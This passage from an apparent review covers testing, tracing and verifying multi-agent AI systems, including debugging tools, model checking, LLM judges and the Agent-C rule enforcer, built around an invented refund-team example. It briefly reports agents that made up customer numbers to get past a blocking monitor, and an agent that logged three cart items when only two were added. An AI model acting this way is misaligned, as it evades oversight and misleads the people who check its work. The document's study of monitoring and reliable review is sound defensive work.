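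Saved tests are most useful after a change, when the author can rerun them together. They do less to widen the range of cases tested, because authors save the cases they thought of. Microsoft acknowledges that makers' confidence grows after "a few test prompts" and "some promising answers". In August, Microsoft (2026) listed customisable test generation and fuller explanations of results among the features it was developing. Salesforce says the assistant in its Agentforce builder already helps authors think through edge cases, but gives no example of an edge case the assistant would suggest.

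Microsoft's agent designer for Business Central, its accounting and operations software, takes a more cautious approach. Authors describe an agent in ordinary language, choose what it may see and do, and give it tasks in a "task playground". In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Create and activate an agent (preview)* stated that the toolkit was available "in sandbox environments only". An author can therefore make mistakes without affecting the company's live records, but the sandbox does not point them out. Authors also have to simulate some situations. Lubenheimer explains that an incoming email cannot yet start one of these agents, so the author has to paste the email into a task.

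The sandbox can contain a copy of the company's real data, which helps with both main difficulties in testing. Real orders include odd combinations that nobody would think to invent, and they often come with a record of what the staff decided. The shop owner could run last year's late orders through the agents and compare the agents' payments with the refunds the shop gave. The owner would first have to remove those refunds from the copy, or the agents could read the answers, much as the forecasting bots did. Staff make mistakes and policies change, so past decisions aren't always the right answers, but each mismatch gives the owner a specific case to think about.

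Microsoft had planned to make the designer generally available in May 2026, but by September, according to Lubenheimer, the target had moved to October. Neither Microsoft's *What's New or Changed in Business Central 2026 release wave 2* (2026), which covers the autumn's main update, nor its page on the November update lists a general release. The designer is therefore probably still restricted to prototyping in sandboxes.

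To put such an agent to work, a company needs a programmer to rebuild it with a separate toolkit, which Microsoft has supported in live systems since version 28.1. Lubenheimer suggests using the prototype's instructions, permissions and record of mistakes as the specification for the new version. That gives the programmer much more detail than a sentence or two would. But the programmer still has to interpret it, so the domain expert who designed the prototype should rerun the same cases on the rebuilt agent.

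## Can a trace show which agent went wrong?

A trace can show which agent went wrong if someone suspects a fault and knows what should have happened. Most tools that make traces readable help people find the faulty step in a run that has visibly failed. Fewer studies have examined whether traces help people notice errors in a run that looks fine, and their results are mixed.

### What a trace holds

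A trace is the record of what each agent received, decided, called and passed on during a run. Suppose a customer of the online shop has three late items at $90 each and has left a note on the order. For the first item, the refund team's trace might look like this:

```
(invented example)

9:00:02  INTAKE AGENT
         reads order system
         finds:   order 1187, R. Diaz, kettle, $90, late
         note:    "No hurry, I'm away until June."
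9:00:03  INTAKE -> POLICY
         order 1187, R. Diaz, kettle, $90
9:00:05  POLICY AGENT
         reason:  "Late items qualify for a full refund."
         refund:  $90     over $200?  no
9:00:05  POLICY -> PAYMENT
         pay $90 to R. Diaz
9:00:07  PAYMENT AGENT
         calls payment service: $90, accepted
```

An attentive reader could find two faults here. The intake agent dropped the note, which appears in the first entry but not in the second. The policy agent compares $200 with the refund for a single item, but the owner might not see why that matters until they find the entries for the other two items and add up the payments.

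The line marked "reason" deserves more caution than the rest because a model writes it, whereas software can record calls and messages as they happen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such explanations may not match the process that produced the decision.

Real traces are much longer. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) examines a team of five agents that exchanged 71 messages, totaling more than 6,000 words, to answer one question about baseball statistics. Their answer was wrong. If the refund team handled 40 late items in a morning, the owner would have 200 entries to read.

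For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems, and all of them found it mentally taxing to get an overall picture from the logs. Besides being long, logs can place related events far apart, and a failed step may not matter because a later one made up for it. The logs also left out some of what the developers wanted to know, such as whether the agents had followed their own plan, so the developers had to work it out themselves. Extra technical detail can make matters worse, as it did for some engineers who used AgentBuilder's debugging view.

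### Finding the fault in a failed run

For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people at a multinational company who work with multi-agent systems. Ten worked in development, research or engineering management, and only two were domain experts with little AI expertise. All 12 described a steep learning curve. One said that agents carry on after something has gone wrong, and another sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix.

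While a team of agents runs, the tool XAgen reads the log and draws a flowchart of the agents, tasks and tools. The boxes in the flowchart light up in order, and clicking one opens its prompt, tool calls and output. The user can comment on the output, edit the agent's settings and run the workflow again. After each task, an LLM judges whether the output meets the requirements and answers yes, no or unsure. XAgen scores these answers as 1, 0 and 0.5, and a ring on the box shows the average over past runs.

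The ring can help a reader find an agent with a poor record, if the judge is reliable and has the right information. XAgen gives the judge the task description, the expected output, any comments from users and the agent's final answer. XAgen has no separate field for what the agent received from the other agents. In the refund team, the policy agent did its task, which was to set a refund for each item. The judge would probably give all three agents full marks for their work on the morning they paid R. Diaz $270.

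Eight people from the same company compared XAgen with raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial dashboard, by trying to improve two workflows that Wang and colleagues had deliberately set up badly. One workflow produced a web page without styling, and the other produced a table of research papers with little more than authors, years and links. Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and they liked the flowchart best. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether participants found more faults or fixed them faster with XAgen, and leave that for later work. The faults were also easy to see in the output, unlike silent semantic errors.

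Some participants pasted the judge's explanations straight into their prompts, and one found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Pasting them in saves effort, but it can also replace the author's standard for a good result with the judge's.

DiLLS, the tool from Sheng and colleagues, has stronger evidence behind it. It works with teams in which a lead agent plans the work and directs the others. During the run, it prompts the agents to report on their plans and progress, then arranges the information in three layers. The top layer lists each plan and its actions, marks every action as completed, failed or not started, and shows where the team abandoned a plan. Opening an action shows the second layer, which lists the operations the agents carried out for it and briefly summarizes each result. The bottom layer is the original log. A developer can therefore quickly see,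 for example, that the team got stuck reading a document, and open only the entries about that document.

Twelve developers each diagnosed two runs in which Magentic-One, a five-agent team from Microsoft, had given a wrong answer. They used DiLLS for one run and a chronological log for the other, with 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log, and rated their confidence at 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. DiLLS helped most with poor plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot in a log because the plan and the actions are far apart.

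Sheng and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not check how many of the reported failures were real, but they did measure agreement. Three people examined each run with each tool, and all three reported 58% of the failures found with DiLLS, compared with 20% of those found with the log. The higher agreement is encouraging, although people who read the same model-written summary could also share its mistakes. One participant caught such a mistake. From the summary alone, a reader would have believed the agents' report of progress under a new plan, but she opened the details and saw that they had only found the same web address again.

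### Testing a suspicion

The owner might notice that the note went missing but still not know whether the policy agent would have acted on it. Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger to answer questions like this. It saves the state of every agent before each message, so a user can return to an earlier message, change it and let the agents continue. An overview shows each new attempt in a column beside the old one. The owner could add the customer's note to the intake agent's message and resume the run. If the policy agent now holds the refund, the hand-off was at fault, but if it still pays, its own instructions probably need work too.

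Rewinding a run to try an edit is a better test than rereading the trace, but it was difficult even for people who knew language models well. Six participants with computer-science backgrounds looked for errors in two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a version of it that could not rewind. With AGDebugger, they spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred AGDebugger, but participants described the errors equally well with either version.

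Epperson and colleagues then gave eight other people a list of the known errors and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. More than half of their 24 edits made an instruction more specific. Only two people succeeded, both by changing an early message. One had the agents use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it.

The others often couldn't tell whether an edit had done anything. As with trial runs, a better result may be luck, so they would have had to repeat the test to check. A change late in a long conversation may also have little effect, because the model's input still includes everything that came before.

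Editing a message also fixes only one run. To fix the refund team for good, the owner would have to change the intake agent's instructions so that it passes on notes every morning. AGDebugger lets users edit such settings, but none of the eight users did, apparently because they feared breaking something. AGDebugger also cannot take back an email or a payment, so the owner should rewind agents only in a sandbox.

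A much older tool let people start from whatever had surprised them. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a "why" button added to Alice, a program in which people build 3D worlds by dragging pieces of code into place. In the paper's example, a student is making a Pac-Man game and expects Pac to shrink when the ghost touches him. When he doesn't, she presses the button and chooses "why didn't Pac resize" from a menu. The Whyline works backwards through the run and shows only the events that prevented the change. In this case, Pac had already eaten the big dot, so the ghost was no longer chasing him.

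The menu itself can correct a programmer's false assumption before the search begins, because it lists only things the program could have done. One participant realised that she had confused two dots when the menu offered no questions about the one she had in mind. Ko and Myers had earlier found that half of all errors in Alice came from false assumptions that programmers made while fixing other errors.

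The study compared five master's students who used the Whyline with four who had built the same game without it. Their experience ranged from beginners' Visual Basic to extensive work in C++ and Java. On average, the students with the Whyline found the cause 7.8 times faster in six matching situations and completed 3.2 of the game's six tasks in 90 minutes, compared with 2.25 for the others. The groups were tiny, and Ko and Myers improved the tool between sessions, so the exact figures mean little. But Ko and Myers (2008) tested a later version for Java and found that, on one task, novices with the tool were twice as fast as experts without it.

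The shop owner's question, "Why didn't the agents ask me about the $270?", has the same form. If ordinary code applies the limit, software could give an exact answer. The code compared $90 with $200 three times, and $90 was never more. This makes it fairly clear that the code checked each amount separately instead of the total. If the limit is in a model's prompt instead, no recorded chain of events connects it to the decision, and the software can offer only the model's own account. This is another reason to put approval rules in code.

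### Noticing that a run was wrong

Participants in the DiLLS and AGDebugger studies knew that their runs had failed, and the Whyline's users could see that Pac had not shrunk. The owner gets no such signal, because the $270 reaches R. Diaz as three ordinary refunds. The owner is also unlikely to read every trace just in case. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents by spot-checking rather than full review.

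*From Review to Reuse* studied a situation closer to the owner's. It surveyed 42 people who use agents at least weekly, and they reported trouble understanding what an agent had done, checking its results and locating errors. In a parallel survey, 39 regular users of workflow tools said that diagrams helped them follow a process and locate failures. The paper's tool, Trace2Flow, therefore turns a finished run into a workflow that the user can inspect, edit and run again.

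Trace2Flow first matches the tool calls in the trace to known building blocks. A language model then works out how the steps connect, and a fixed program draws the graph and checks that each step can use what the previous one produced. The model also receives the user's original request, so the graph could conceivably show what the user asked for instead of what the agent did. Restricting the model to operations found in the trace reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still chooses the connections.

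Twenty regular users of AI agents watched replays of finished runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. In half of the 46 sessions, they saw only the chat, with the prompt, a list of completed steps and the output. In the other half, they could also open the workflow. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) with the chat alone and 15 of 23 (65%) with the workflow, but the benefit depended heavily on the kind of error:

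| What went wrong | Noticed with chat only | Noticed with the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out the sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but did not use them to filter out repeats | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

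The workflow helped most when the error changed the workflow's shape. In the books example, one participant saw two branches and remarked, "There should be a third branch." The workflow helped least with the fictional place, where the steps were in order and the reader had to question a fact. The $200 fault is more like the error about the fictional place, because it doesn't change the workflow's shape.

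How people checked also mattered. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them compared it to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". Those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to be right, but an editor could make the comparison easier by showing the request, the step and its result side by side.

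These results probably overstate how much the tool helps. Every run in the study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The workflow may have helped people notice errors, or it may only have made them more suspicious. Participants also received a description of the workplace situation, which they could compare with the prompt. The shop owner has only the sentence that caused the trouble and their memory of what they meant by it.

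On a related follow-up task, participants succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions when they edited the workflow and in 13 of 23 when they wrote a new prompt with the old one available. This difference could be due to chance. Six of the seven people with recent experience of workflow tools preferred editing the workflow, compared with three of the other 13.

Reuse makes the first review more important, because any error it misses will be repeated. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to compare percentage growth but compared sums instead. Both methods gave the same answer in that case, so an automatic grader accepted the run. A coding agent then wrote reusable instructions from the run, and these kept the shortcut. An agent that followed them got 67% of such tasks right, compared with 87% for an agent without them. The coding agent did notice the shortcut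 when it turned the same run into a program. For that job, it had both the trace and the general form of the request, and was told to plan first. The error was in the trace, but finding it required comparing the trace with what the task was supposed to achieve.

### When a clear trace misleads

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps. They first tested the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two. A trace can therefore be wrong even about what happened, if an entry is the agent's own report and not a record from the system it acted on.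 For refunds, the payment service's records are more reliable than the payment agent's messages.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising a finished run, built around a flowchart, citations or a specification of the task. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the specification. This seems to contradict the success of Trace2Flow and the popularity of XAgen's flowchart. The results probably differ because the errors here lay in the details of a step, such as the wrong figure from a web page, whereas two of Trace2Flow's four errors changed the graph. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a tidy flowchart of the refund team would look reasonable too.

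The final design stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. The extra confidence of the developers who used DiLLS could be a similar side effect, since nobody knows how many of their findings were correct.

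Other recent tools have made traces easier to understand. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports that people correctly answered 95% of questions about coding agents' traces with a visual display and 76% with the original logs. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a new interface raised eight people's accuracy from 80% to 93%. But the owner could correctly answer every question about R. Diaz's refunds, including how many there were and whether anyone approved them, and still not realise that $270 should have needed approval. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes that future studies use a more useful measure, how often reviewers approve work that is wrong.

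A trace doesn't record what the author meant, but it can be arranged to make a mismatch easier to see. Most of these tools organise a run by agent or by step, while the owner thinks about customers. A line reading "R. Diaz: three refunds, $270 in total, no approval" uses only information already in the trace, and would probably expose the fault faster than a flowchart. A list of assumptions could also help if it included "the $200 limit applies to each item".

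Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that any review after the run comes too late, because the finished result hides the agent's choices. Their spreadsheet agent, PISTA, starts with a list of requirements that the user can change. It then pauses whenever it alters data or makes a choice that affects later steps. Sixteen people compared it with an ordinary agent, and users reported catching errors that they would have missed in the finished sheet. But pausing doesn't tell people what to look for. In an earlier study with a simpler version, all eight participants wanted a "second pair of eyes" to point out problems they had not considered. The shop owner could not step through 40 refunds every morning, but could reasonably do so for the first few runs.

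### How few of the readers were non-experts

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who know much more about software than the shop owner does. All 12 developers who tested DiLLS had built multi-agent systems, and all 14 people who tested AGDebugger had experience with language models. XAgen's eight testers had varying experience of developing AI systems. Six of the eight people in the early spreadsheet study came from computer science or electrical engineering. Trace2Flow's participants were probably the closest to non-expert authors, since 13 of the 20 had not built or edited an automated workflow in the past month, but they all used agents every week. The two domain experts whom Wang and colleagues interviewed described what they wanted from a tool, but this doesn't show that they could find a fault with one.

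The tests also mostly used tasks or workflows that the researchers had chosen. People who review agents they built know what they wanted, so they should recognise some wrong results that a stranger would accept. But an ambiguous line in a trace can mislead them, just as it can in a preview. An owner who sees "over $200? no" beside R. Diaz's name may think it refers to the customer's total and assume that the agents have already added it up.

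## Can software catch what the author misses?

Software can catch some of the author's mistakes, but every automatic check has to compare the specification with something else, such as the rules of the file format, a formula, or a language model's interpretation of the request. Few checks compare it with what the author meant. If the builder misread the shop owner's $200 limit at the start, the refund team could still pass all of these checks.

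*Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a review for people who build simulations, repeats the standard distinction between verification and validation. Verification checks whether someone is "building the model right", meaning whether the program matches its design, while validation checks whether they are "building the right model". Most automatic checks of agents are verification, but finding a silent semantic error requires validation.

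### Guiding a non-expert to a proof

Model checking can give a firmer answer than trial runs. A model checker takes a model and a property written in logic. The model lists the situations (states) the agents can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. The checker determines whether the property holds in every course of events the model allows. If the model includes orders with three late items, the checker will cover that case, which twenty trial runs could miss.

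Writing the model and the property normally takes an expert. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, describe a model checker for multi-agent systems that people can also use without knowing formal methods. Experts upload two files, while non-experts answer questions on a web page. In the paper's example, the user first specifies two agents, four states (S0 to S3) and three actions (A, B and C). The user then enters which actions each agent can take in each state and where they lead. For instance, in state S1 the second agent can take action A to move to S2, or B or C to move to S3. VITAMIN draws the result as a graph for the user to confirm. Finally, the user enters the property to check, here whether the two agents can reach S3 by working together, and VITAMIN reports that they can.

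The questions are simple, but there can be many. Even this toy system has 24 combinations of agent, state and action (2 × 4 × 3). The shop owner would also have to think of the refund team as a set of states and decide, for example, whether "waiting for my answer" is one state or two if the agents behave differently after a day. The graph could reveal a missing arrow, but Ferrando and Malvone present no tests with users, so it is unclear how many non-experts would finish the questions or notice a mistake in the graph.

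In the example, the user still had to write the property in ATL. Aruta and colleagues removed that step in 2026 by connecting their plain-language translator to VITAMIN. If the translator is unavailable or returns a malformed formula, VITAMIN falls back on its own generator. The translation also goes through the model checker's parser, so only well-formed formulas reach the checker. This stops syntactic errors but not well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. Even the best translator in their tests got about one requirement in seven wrong.

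### How a correct proof can mislead

Suppose the owner types, "Payments over $200 need my approval," meaning the total paid to one customer. The translator applies the limit to each payment instead:

```
(invented example)

Generated property:
  G (payment_over_200 -> owner_approved)

In words:
  At every moment, if the payment being made is over $200,
  the owner has approved it.
```

The formula is well formed, so it goes to the model checker, which follows every possible order through the model. One of them belongs to R. Diaz, the customer with three late items, and nobody asks the owner about it:

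| Step | Paid to R. Diaz so far | Is this payment over $200? | Generated property | What the owner meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | No | Holds | Holds |
| 2 | $180 | No | Holds | Holds |
| 3 | $270 | No | Holds | Broken |

The property "if the payment is over $200, then the owner has approved it" can fail only when a payment is over $200. None of R. Diaz's payments is over $200, so they can't violate it. If the agents also ask the owner about every payment above that amount, the checker will find no violation and correctly report that the property holds. But the owner will probably read this as "no customer can get more than $200 without my approval", which is false. The word "verified" may also make the owner watch the payments less closely.

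A proof can also mislead even when the formula is right, because it applies to the model and not to the agents. If the owner's graph shows the policy agent waiting indefinitely for an answer, but the real platform moves on after a day, the proof doesn't apply to the real team. In their review, Dantas and colleagues add that checking a fixed graph in advance cannot cover plans that agents make up during a run, and that checking each agent separately can miss problems that arise only when they interact.

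Model checking may still help ordinary users. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of 12 people in which VeriPlan, a tool that uses model checking, improved participants' plans and satisfaction. But people who make better plans might not notice a wrongly translated rule.

### Can a language model judge the meaning?

Unlike a model checker, an LLM judge can read the author's sentence. Aruta and colleagues tested how reliable such judges are by giving six models a plain-language requirement, the experts' own formula for it and a generated formula, and asking whether the generated one was faithful. Two human experts independently labelled 599 of the same translations. They disagreed about three and settled two after discussion, which left 598 agreed labels to compare with the judges' answers.

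The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck. If two people each approved 70% of formulas at random, they would still agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so a raw score of 58% would be worthless. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges cover:

```
         observed agreement - chance agreement
kappa =  -------------------------------------
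                 1 - chance agreement
```

The best judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with the experts 81.8% of the time. Its kappa was 0.59, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement, so the judge achieved roughly 26 of the 44 percentage points possible above chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Kappa |
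|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4 was the best translator in the study when it had examples to follow, but it was one of the worst judges. It and GPT-5.2 rejected many formulas only because a fact had a different name, despite instructions to accept clear renamings. The experts reviewed 186 translations that both models had rejected and Llama had accepted, and they agreed with Llama on 160. All the scores would probably be higher on a random sample, since the audit deliberately included many translations on which the judges disagreed. All six judges used the same prompt, and a different one might have made the GPT models less strict.

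Kappa counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a false alarm only wastes a few minutes of the author's time, while a wrong approval lets a silent error through. In those 186 cases, the strict judges raised 160 false alarms, and Llama approved 26 wrong formulas. An author who cares most about safety might prefer the strict judges, but with about six false alarms for every real error, most people would soon stop reading the warnings.

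The experts' labels are not beyond question either. One requirement includes the condition that a help desk must keep a case open until it has confirmed the resolution. In ATL, "p U q" means that p stays true until q becomes true. A model wrote the two facts in the wrong order:

```
Intended:  case_open U resolution_confirmed
Written:   resolution_confirmed U case_open
```

Under the paper's definition of U, the second formula is true as soon as the case is open. The help desk could close the case a minute later without confirming anything, and a model checker would report no error. All six judges rejected the translation, as did one of the two experts at first, but after discussion both experts called it faithful. The judges appear to have been right, but the audit counted their rejection against them. One case out of 598 hardly affects the scores, but it shows that two specialists can approve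 a reversed condition after looking at it closely.

These judges also had an easier job than a judge in an agent builder would have, because they could compare each formula with the experts' answer. A judge checking the refund team would have only the owner's sentence, which it may misread just as the builder did. XAgen's automatic score has this weakness, since its judge works from the task description and the agent's output.

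### Finding and repairing errors automatically

The study of what-if tools, *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, by Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, tested what models can do without a reference answer. Their system takes a question such as "What would customer churn be if complaints were reduced by 50%?" and writes a specification with named fields for things like the data to use, the goal and the limits. A fixed program then turns the specification into an interactive tool. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered 405 questions, and 578 of the 1,215 specifications were wrong. Gathani and colleagues sorted the errors into nine classes:

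| Kind of error | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Broken formatting | A stray comma or quotation mark |
| Form | Duplicated content | The same experiment appears twice |
| Form | Missing parts | There is no target for a goal |
| Form | Misused format | The target and the value are swapped |
| Meaning | Wrong analysis | Sets a score to 0.5 instead of raising it by 0.5 |
| Meaning | Wrong variables | Reports the effect on sales but leaves out the effect on views |
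| Meaning | Wrong goal or limit | Ignores a cap on weekly advertisements |
| Meaning | Wrong part of the data | Covers all emails instead of one type |
| Meaning | Wrong or missing settings | Lists the least important factors instead of the most important |

Most of the wrong specifications had errors of meaning. In the last example, the specification contained -5 where it needed 5, and the resulting chart looked just like a correct one. Running the tool and fixing whatever fails would not catch such errors, because they don't cause failures.

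When the researchers asked models whether each specification contained an error, the models were right 64% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.218. Always answering "no error" would have been right about 56% of the time, since the human reviewers found errors in 44% of the specifications. The paper also gives 64% as the share of specifications that the models flagged. Together, these figures would imply a kappa of about 0.30, so one of them may be a mistake, but the models were poor at detecting errors on any of these numbers.

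They were no better at identifying what was wrong. Given definitions and examples of the nine classes, they reached a kappa of about 0.23 to 0.25, and they reported errors between 3 and 23 times as often as people did. In an earlier part of the same study, a judge that had the reference answer agreed with human scoring in 90% of 40 cases, with a kappa of 0.85. That judge scored finished tools, not specifications, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests how much a reference answer helps.

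Repair went better because people did the diagnosis. For each wrong specification, a person chose the type of error, and the model then received a description of that error, instructions for fixing it, and two or three worked examples. The number of wrong specifications fell from 578 to 238, and the share of correct ones rose from 52% to 80%, as judged by two people who compared the repaired specifications with the reference answers. The 80% therefore shows what a model can do after an expert has found the fault, but finding the fault is what a shop owner needs most help with.

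Repair also introduced new faults. Gathani and colleagues counted kinds of error rather than individual errors, and more than 30 kinds first appeared after repair. Seven of these formed a tenth class, in which the model replaced one part of the specification with another. For example, one question asked what would happen if customers with one product had more, while keeping all other customers in the comparison. The repaired specification dropped the other customers. As in the mission where a repair made two trucks take turns, the model fixed the reported problem but changed something else. Gathani and colleagues suggest letting the model edit only the faulty field, which would reduce this risk.

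Before any model wrote a specification, two trained people read the 405 questions to decide what each one meant, and at first they disagreed about 179 of them (44%). They settled nearly all of these through discussion, but a detector given only the question can't discuss it with the person who asked it.

### Rules from a plain-language policy

Translation can work well when somebody has already written a detailed policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces formal rules while an agent runs. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, such as one that looks up an order, a solver checks whether the action would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. If it would, Agent-C blocks the action and makes the model try another.

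One policy in the tests of Agent-C requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply with the demand, even though the policy was in its prompt. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a second set from the plain-language policies. They tested both sets on a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an online shop, using a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent:

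| Rules | Followed the policy | Followed the policy and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.48% | 11.30% |
| Written by hand | 100% | 42.11% |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 42.11% |

This is good evidence that a model can turn a clear policy into usable rules, and that such rules can make an agent more useful as well as safer. But the generated rules were tested with only one agent model and one set of tasks, and with ordinary customers who did not try to cheat. Agent-C blocks any action that breaks its rules, so we should expect it to score 100% for following the policy if the same rules are used to calculate the score. The second score is more informative, because it suggests that the generated rules blocked legitimate work no more than the hand-written ones did. It is weaker evidence about whether the rules are too loose, which matters mainly when a customer asks for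 something forbidden. The generated rules also tended to include checks that the hand-written ones did not.

Even a hand-written rule can be looser than its policy. The printed rule for refunds accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so something else, perhaps the payment tool, has to. Kamath and colleagues call the rule a faithful translation, and in their shop it may be. If a builder copied it into a shop without the other check, a refund could go to a stranger's card.

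An agent can still fail at its job when a monitor blocks its bad actions. Dantas and colleagues describe another study of customer-service agents, in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents made up customer numbers to get past the monitor. The study doesn't contradict Agent-C's results, because it used different models and a different monitor, and nobody has repeated it. But it is a reason to measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

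### What software can find without knowing the intent

Software can find some faults from the specification alone. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a program that extracts the workflow graph from four common agent frameworks and checks it for structural problems, such as a step that leads nowhere or an exit that no path reaches. It can check a graph with 5,000 boxes in less than a second, and it produces an example path that shows the fault. Of 18 workflows that the researchers built for the study, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule requiring a human approval step. Because the researchers built the examples themselves, the percentages are weak evidence of how common these faults are in real workflows. A dead end is almost always a mistake, but software can report a missing approval step only after somebody has decided that the workflow needs one.

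Besides dead ends, a solver can find conflicting rules by searching for an order that two rules apply to but that cannot satisfy them both. It can also check whether any order can make a condition true, and report a problem if none can. This second check is a useful addition to model checking, because a property of the form "if the payment is over $200" always holds when no payment is over $200. In a shop whose most expensive item costs $180, a $200 limit on each item would pass every proof but never cause the agents to ask the owner anything.

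When a sentence has two readings, software can test both. For the three rovers, VITAMIN could check whether the model satisfies the formula that requires each rover to stay safe alone, and the one that requires them to stay safe together. If both formulas hold, or both fail, the result is the same whichever reading the user meant. If only the second holds, the user has to decide which guarantee they need.

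None of these findings shows which version is right, so the software should put them to the author as questions about a specific case:

| What the software finds | Example in the refund team | Question for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A contradiction | One rule pays every refund within a day, and another waits for approval | "You are away for two days when a $250 refund comes up. Should it wait or go out?" |
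| A condition that never applies | The limit is $200 for each item, but no item costs that much | "The agents would never ask you about a refund. Is that what you want?" |
| A missing case | There is no arrow for an unanswered request | "If you haven't answered after a day, should the agents keep waiting, pay or cancel?" |
| Readings that give different results | "Late" could refer to the promised date or the carrier's latest estimate | "An order was due yesterday, but the carrier now says tomorrow. Refund it today?" |

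These questions should produce fewer false alarms than asking a model whether anything looks wrong, because each starts from a fault or a difference that the software can demonstrate. But if a rule is a paragraph in a prompt, a model first has to translate it into a form the software can check, and the translation can be wrong. A model would probably also write the questions, and a vague question could bring the ambiguity back.

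The checks also cannot find a rule that nobody wrote, such as an exception for customers who have already received a replacement parcel.
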